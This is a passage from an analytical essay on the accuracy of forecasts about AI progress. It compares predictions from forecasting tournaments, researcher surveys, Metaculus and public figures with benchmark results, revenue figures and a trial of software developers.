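He was also somewhat lucky. If the questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have both results land between the 34th and 66th percentiles only about one time in ten. But luck alone can't explain the contrast with 2021, when both results were far outside the expected range.

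Other forecasters had mixed results in the second round. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's predictions were slightly higher than Steinhardt's. The page for the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% for 2023, which was 6.7 points too high. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, although they had until mid-August and could read Steinhardt's published forecasts. Their median in July was 72.5%, while Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

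### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecast of 2.3% came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

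The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across these three outcomes and Olympiad gold, the average probability was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

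The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH from the start. In their first round of forecasts, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. Some of them may not have seen that result in time, since it came out close to the first deadline. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but the new forecasts were still too low.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so even the lower forecast was about 32 times the actual amount.

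Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend on each question. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the algorithm either.

This doesn't show that the algorithm would have predicted AI's progress, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about quantities that change slowly. In the ten months before Minerva, the best score on MATH stayed close to 6.9%, so extending that trend would have given an even lower forecast than Hypermind's.

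### Later expert forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

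Their forecast was more than five years too late, but they may have misjudged the virologists' scores as well as AI's. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. Someone who expected virologists to score 60% would have predicted a much later date for AI to match them, even with a perfect forecast of AI's score.

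The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports another low forecast, from a panel the institute surveys monthly. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

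But the website that runs this benchmark keeps changing the problems, and a later set may be harder. A reader also pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2's five solutions were a smaller advance than a rise from one to five.

With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them solved five or more. Because the question asks for the best score, the luckiest model can determine the answer. The forecast of 14% was too low for that question, but perhaps not far off as an estimate of how well the models could program.

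The same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest reported was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks, although some of the panel may have answered after seeing the result.

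Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months to the end of the year takes about 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. The experts had therefore roughly continued the older, slower trend and given little weight to the faster recent one. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% success only by 2030. Together, the two forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years.

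### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that gives the best evidence on how well people who follow AI closely can forecast it. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 while it was open, and about two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement. Of the 421 participants, 73% said they had academic or professional experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

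Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a strong human solution scores 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

The forecasters were too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills (they predicted 62%, and the result was 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer (they predicted 60%, and the result was 72.6%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in software (they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%).

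Some of these results are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and some of the strongest models were never tested on it. The OSWorld problems changed substantially during the year. For FrontierMath, participants saw a starting score of about 24%, which OpenAI had measured for o3. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

The announcement of o3 also strongly affected forecasts for FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The near-perfect overall median therefore combines forecasts from people who had not seen o3's jump in score with forecasts from people who slightly overreacted to it.

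The participants could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, so the participants were well calibrated there. For the revenues of AI companies, only 58% of the intervals did.

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an outdated baseline. It listed the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, closing some 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

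Participants' results were less consistent on other consequences of AI. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

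Lifland announced a new AI Digest survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions run until the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already scored some predictions she made separately for 2026.

Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts in the 2025 survey were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3 was announced. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would rise from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about five months. By early March she thought this forecast was clearly too cautious.

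She also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and AI seemed likely to make a coherent four-minute film by December.

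Cotra thought that AI had met the spirit of only one of the harder tasks, which was to write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal. Other people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough without help. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities imply that AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August count fits that well. Her conclusion depends on how early in the year AI managed the tasks, and on her own judgment in unclear cases. She also relied heavily on two AI models to do the scoring.

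### The results together

The table lists the main forecasts. For the tournament, the figures for AI are the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened.

| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, Aug.–Sept. 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Result at 41st percentile | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
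| | MMLU, June 2023 | Result at 66th percentile | 86.4% | Slightly too low |
| Tournament, June–Oct. 2022 (169 people; experts / superforecasters) | MATH score | 21.4% / 9.3% | Happened | Too low |
| | MMLU score | 25% / 7.2% | Happened | Too low |
| | QuALITY score | 43.5% / 20.1% | Happened | Too low |
| | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% / 2.3% | Happened | Too low |
| | Price of green hydrogen, 2024 | $3.50 / $4.50 per kg | $7.50 | Too hopeful |
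| | Carbon captured from air, 2024 | 0.60 / 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million | Too hopeful |
| 46 biology experts and 22 forecasters, before April 2025 | AI matches best virology team | After 2030 (most participants) | By April 2025 | Too late |
| AI Digest survey, Nov. 2024–Jan. 2025 (421 people) | RE-Bench, 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| | FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
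| | Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| | OSWorld, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| | AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Expert panel, Nov.–Dec. 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (experts / superforecasters) | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 / 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Still open |

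### How much of this is bias

Far more of the AI forecasts were too low than too high, but the surprises in the table are not all independent. MATH and MMLU appear in three of the exercises, and the same improvements in language models raised both scores. Many of the later surprises also share a cause, which is that o3 and its successors work through a problem at length before answering. The table may therefore reflect only two or three technical advances that forecasters didn't foresee.

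The most recent rows also have a selection effect, because forecasts that underestimated AI can be proved wrong sooner than those that overestimated it. A forecast that AI will match virologists after 2030 can already be proved too late, but not yet too early. The panel's 14% for 2026 could be proved too low within weeks, but not too high until the end of the year. The biology study asked about 13 possible capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached one and probably another. The others will provide a fairer test, but only over many years. Old forecasts of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because only dates that were too early could be proved wrong.

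Benchmarks also limit how wrong a forecast can be in each direction. The best score on a fixed test never falls, and on MATH it was 6.9% in 2021, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. A forecaster who was too high as often as too low would still have made larger errors on the low side. The limits reverse near the top of the scale, where a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low.

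Errors in percentage points are therefore hard to compare. One solution is to compare the number of correct answers per wrong answer. On SWE-bench Verified, participants in the 2025 survey expected 7.3 correct answers per wrong answer and AI gave 4.2, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. On OSWorld, they expected 1.5 and AI gave 2.65, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8. The two errors are about the same size by this measure, although they were 7.1 and 12.6 percentage points.

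Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, AI did about 1.3 times better than forecast on this measure (0.9 to 1.8 within one standard error). The 2025 survey therefore provides no clear evidence of bias on benchmarks. The 2021 forecast for MATH was much further off, at seven times too low.

A larger set of questions produced similar results. Metaculus began a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias in the crowd's forecasts, though they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

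Prieto warned that some of the other measures may have little to do with AI. For example, one tracks supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Even so, the forecasters did not underestimate everything about AI, since their forecasts for papers and computing power were not too low.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public.

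The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI simply because they expected more change, and AI changed fast. They also expected more change on the climate questions, and their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, where change was slow, were further off than the superforecasters'.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial of laboratory skills. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, but the difference was not significant.

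For the group with AI, the median forecast was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists, with biosecurity experts in between. But the virologists also predicted 30% for the group without AI, so much of their error came from overestimating beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the types of forecaster could also be due to chance.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the spring of 2026, the expert panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than its experts expected. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so "expert" does not mean the same thing in every forecasting exercise.

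Discussion may also move experts' forecasts closer to those of superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of Cotra and Piper's review found that the experts had started much higher, then lowered their forecasts during the debate. Cotra expected training costs to pass $1 billion by 2025. If she is right, the experts would have been more accurate if they had ignored the superforecasters' arguments.

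### Whether the bias has shrunk

People who follow AI closely have become much better since 2021 at forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close, and so were most of the AI Digest survey's for 2025. The panel of experts from a wider range of backgrounds still forecast too low in late 2025, when it predicted LiveCodeBench Pro Hard scores only a year ahead.

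The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions differed too. Forecasters in 2021 had almost no history of progress on MATH. In the 2025 survey, most participants answered after o3 had raised the best scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The panel had to forecast scores on a test on which the leading models had each solved a single problem. People may forecast a score well only once it has started to rise, however closely they follow the field.

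Strong beliefs about AI's future don't seem to explain the good results. In the 2025 survey, participants who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, both groups were volunteers already interested in AI.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have erred in both directions, which is evidence against a steady bias. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025, then underestimated progress on software and mathematics in 2026. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks in its earlier tournament and too high on MATH in 2023. Revenue is the clearest exception, since both Cotra and the median participant in the 2025 survey expected little more than half of the actual figure.

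## What surveys of AI researchers show about long-range dates

Repeated surveys of AI researchers show how their predicted dates for human-level AI change over time and with the wording of the question. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

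AI Impacts emails its survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used five conferences and a journal. Asterisk puts the response rate at 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. In the latest survey it was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

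A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for such a bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the people who didn't reply think.

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. They estimate when such machines will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them.

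Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so the date depends partly on the analyst's choices. Rounding can also shift the date by a year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the 50% point 36.6 years away, which some accounts report as 2059 and others as 2060.

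| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### How the nearer milestones turned out

The surveys also cover narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and AI has since reached some of them. In 2023 Asterisk scored the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. Of the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone, six had proved too early and six too late, which suggests no bias in either direction. Respondents correctly expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

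But one could also count eight forecasts as too early, using the years in Asterisk's own table. AI reached three of these milestones six months to a year after the forecast date, and the other five, including folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players, were overdue. A ninth forecast, for translation, was due in 2023 and still unresolved. Asterisk may have counted some near misses as correct.

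Two of the six forecasts counted as too late are also doubtful. Asterisk's table for the 2016 survey lists AI as able to reconstruct a scene from video and show it from a new angle by 2021, and to transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022. Its table for the 2022 survey lists both milestones as not yet reached.

| How the 2016 milestones are counted | Forecast too early | Forecast too late |
|---|---|---|
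| Asterisk's count | 6 | 6 |
| Every listed year taken literally | 8 | 6 |
| The same, with the two doubtful milestones unmet | 8 | 4 |
| Only milestones that AI had reached | 3 | 6 |

The overdue milestones are the hardest to judge. A task counts as "feasible" in the surveys if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year, but Asterisk scored whether AI had done it. For example, no AI had beaten the best human Angry Birds players, but a leading lab might have managed it if it had tried. If all five overdue tasks were feasible by their predicted dates, most of the dates the 2016 respondents gave were too late.

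The result also depends on which tasks the survey asked about. Cotra and Piper note that progress in games and robotics was slower than the 2016 respondents expected, while progress in language and programming was faster. The average error can therefore be close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A survey with fewer questions about video games would have made the same researchers look too cautious.

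For the 2022 survey, Asterisk found that nine milestones had happened sooner than forecast and none later. The lack of late milestones means little, because the survey's earliest 50% date was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. AI had also reached three of the nine before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but AI Impacts kept the poker question so that the surveys would match, and the 2022 respondents answered 2027.

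The size of the errors is better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so early. If their probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever happen that early. Even excluding the three that AI had already reached, at least five of the other 29 did. However, ChatGPT alone, released three months after the survey closed, accounted for five of the nine milestones. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They had made one large mistake about language models, which affected many of their answers.

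The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks would come first. The correlation between the expected and actual order was 0.1 to 0.2. They expected Angry Birds to be solved soonest, but it was still unsolved when Asterisk's article appeared.

Respondents to the latest survey expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, the forecast was 28 years too late, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

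### Why the wording matters

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later in the latest survey and 104 years later in 2022.

Both the tasks question and the occupations question include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", although Sarma and colleagues say that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers to the two questions, but they point out that only the tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue undisturbed. Before the occupations question, respondents also estimate when machines could replace truck drivers,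 surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

The gap makes it hard to say which way the researchers are biased. If machines reached this level in 2070, the latest survey's date for tasks would be 28 years too early and its date for occupations 28 years too late.

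Respondents also answer differently when asked for a date than when asked for a probability. Half name the years in which they expect the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others give the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% date for all tasks at 2040, 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities implied 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

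This difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it can't explain that change, because both surveys used both versions. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was nearer than the combined date from 2022, which was 37 years away. Grace and colleagues also found that sampling error among respondents who named years couldn't plausibly explain such a large change.

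Respondents also gave a less direct forecast by estimating how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it. If a third of the distance had taken ten years, for example, the rest would take another twenty at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about all tasks. The projection assumed a constant rate, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been slower.

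This could mean that the researchers' direct answers didn't account enough for the progress they had seen. But a machine that can do every task isn't possible until the slowest area has caught up, so the direct answers should give a later date than the projection for a typical area.

### What repeated revisions show

Revisions can reveal a bias before anyone knows the outcome, because a forecaster who uses her evidence well should expect her future revisions to average zero. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably learning too slowly.

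Suppose that in 2020 a group thinks a machine is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2020 and 2060, so its average date is 2040. There is a one in four chance that the machine arrives by 2030, in which case the average arrival date is 2025. Otherwise the possible dates run from 2030 to 2060, and the average is 2045. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

¼ × 2025 + ¾ × 2045 = 2040

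so the expected revision is zero. But if the machine hasn't arrived by 2030, the group should move its date five years later. Surveys of dates for human-level AI continue only while it hasn't arrived, so without other news their dates should drift slowly later. Dates that keep moving earlier are therefore somewhat stronger evidence of slow learning than they seem.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved earlier three times, by 1, 13 and 5 years. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be earlier one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. The forecast date for AI to do all occupations first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.

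Older surveys weaken the pattern further. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013. The 2016 survey produced a later date, but the most recent date, 2042, falls within that earlier range. However, Müller and Bostrom surveyed different people, as did Michie in 1972, who found a median answer of about fifty years.

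Changes in who responds could also move the AI Impacts dates, even if nobody changed their mind. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. In the first three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. This is less of a problem for the change between 2022 and 2023, because researchers from the venues added in 2023 gave similar answers to those from the original two.

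Most of the shift towards earlier dates came between those two surveys, when ChatGPT came out. A single widely seen surprise can cause one large revision even in a group that learns well. The further shift of five years by December 2024 is more suggestive of a persistent tendency to underestimate progress, because those respondents had known about ChatGPT for two years. But there were also new advances in 2024, and one extra revision can't show whether the researchers should have expected faster progress.

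The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of changing respondents by surveying the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on its panel predicted the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These people changed their minds, but one revision isn't enough to tell whether they learn slowly.

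From 2016 to 2022, respondents' dates moved later for 27 of the 32 milestones in Asterisk's table, and the median change was three years. But the three largest changes were to earlier dates, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 years for winning the Putnam mathematics competition and 14 years for writing a bestselling novel. From 2022 to 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 milestones and later for 11.

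The later dates in 2022 look like overcorrection, although almost all the respondents were new to the survey and so were not correcting their own failed answers. Several near-term forecasts from 2016 had failed by then, and AI was about to reach many of the language milestones to which the 2022 respondents gave later dates. The forecast for the school essay, for example, moved from 2023, which was right, to 2025.

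Asterisk suggests instead that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. It cites "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Someone who thinks "six years" is the right answer for a hard but solvable problem will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. On this view, the earlier respondents did well partly because AI happened to reach the moderately hard tasks around the dates they gave.

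In the table, 15 of the 32 median dates from 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 22 of those from 2022 were exactly five or ten years away. Such round numbers are unlikely to come from detailed models of each task. But respondents didn't keep every waiting time the same. If they had, each date would have moved six years later, whereas the median moved only three.

### Dates from Metaculus and the expert panel

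Metaculus forecasts of general AI have recently moved later. In August 2025 the median date for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, and on 26 July 2026 the site's question list showed August 2028. To qualify, a system must pass the SAT college admission test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. It must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and explain its choices to the judges.

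The date moved 16 months later in about 11 months, so the wait grew from roughly 20 months to 25. Forecasters could have made much of this revision without any bad news. If they think the chance of success is the same in every month until it happens, the median wait stays at 20 months while the question remains open, and the date moves 11 months later. Only the other five months would need an explanation, such as slower progress than they expected or a stricter reading of the requirements.

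Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, the wait Metaculus forecasters expected for both weaker and stronger versions of general AI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025. But these forecasters don't always revise in one direction, and they recently moved their dates later, as Eli Lifland did when he revised his *AI 2027* model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a date close to the AI Impacts one, but in answer to a different question. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

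The 2050 date assumes that the event happens at some point, so it is earlier than the date without that condition. If there is an 80% chance that the event ever happens, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the panel's figures. This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

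The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. It doesn't need to do physical work such as folding laundry or wiring a house. The panel's date is later than 2042, although the easier definition should make it earlier, even with the added requirements that the system be commercially available and convince most of the panel. The later date probably has more to do with who answered and how they understood the question than with the definition.

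Nobody can score these final dates yet. The first check on the 2023 survey comes at the end of 2027. Its respondents gave high-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance of arriving by then, so its absence would fit their forecast.

People may disagree about whether general AI has arrived, even after it has. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about general AI, defined more loosely as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already exists, while 3.9% said nobody will ever build it.

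## Forecasts that were too bold, especially about practical use

The best evidence that forecasters still expect AI developments too early comes from predictions about practical use. Someone who predicts when AI will replace a profession has to judge both what AI will be able to do and how long people will take to rely on it, so she can be right about AI's abilities and still be years too early.

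### Predictions by well-known people

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Nearly ten years later, American hospitals were struggling to fill radiology posts, and in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places.

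Hinton had made two forecasts. The first, that software would read scans better than people, is hard to score because the answer varies by type of scan. The second, that hospitals would stop needing radiologists, assumed that reading scans was most of the job, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

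Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no Tesla did. In April 2019 he said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo had been carrying the public around part of Phoenix without a driver since 2020, so a forecast that driverless taxis would exist by 2020 would have been correct. Musk's forecast failed because he expected them to go from none to a million in a year.

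Musk also predicted in July 2020 that AI smarter than people was less than five years away. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* now lists his date for artificial general intelligence as the end of 2026, the most aggressive public claim in its table. "Smarter than any person" has no agreed test, but the first two forecasts are hard to defend. At the end of 2025 the best AI systems could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but they failed about half the software tasks that take a programmer five hours.

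Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That autumn, Google put its own share at about half. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, but most listeners would have assumed he meant code in general, and on that reading his date was too early.

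The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it saves. If a programmer spends a third of her time typing code, AI that writes 90% of it frees at most 30% of her time, and she has to spend some of that time checking the result.

The same month, Anthropic made the larger forecast that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

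These forecasts were badly wrong, but they aren't a fair sample. Company leaders have an incentive to make bold claims, which help attract investors and staff. People also remember a prediction with a specific date best when it fails. A handful of failures by three famous men can't show how often the field is wrong, and Musk's repeated errors may mainly be evidence about Musk. Arthur C. Clarke's list of mistaken sceptics was just as selective.

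Other forecasters in the same scorecard were much more cautious. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has a similar interest in seeming close to success, gave about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave about 28%. Company leaders may be right despite their interest in bold claims, and they see systems that nobody outside has tested. But if a leader would say much the same thing whether or not the evidence was good, the forecast gives listeners little reason to change their minds.

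### METR's trial with software developers

METR ran an experiment in 2025 that avoids most of these problems, because forecasters predicted the result before METR measured it. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models from early 2025.

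| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task | A task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 19% more | 143 minutes |

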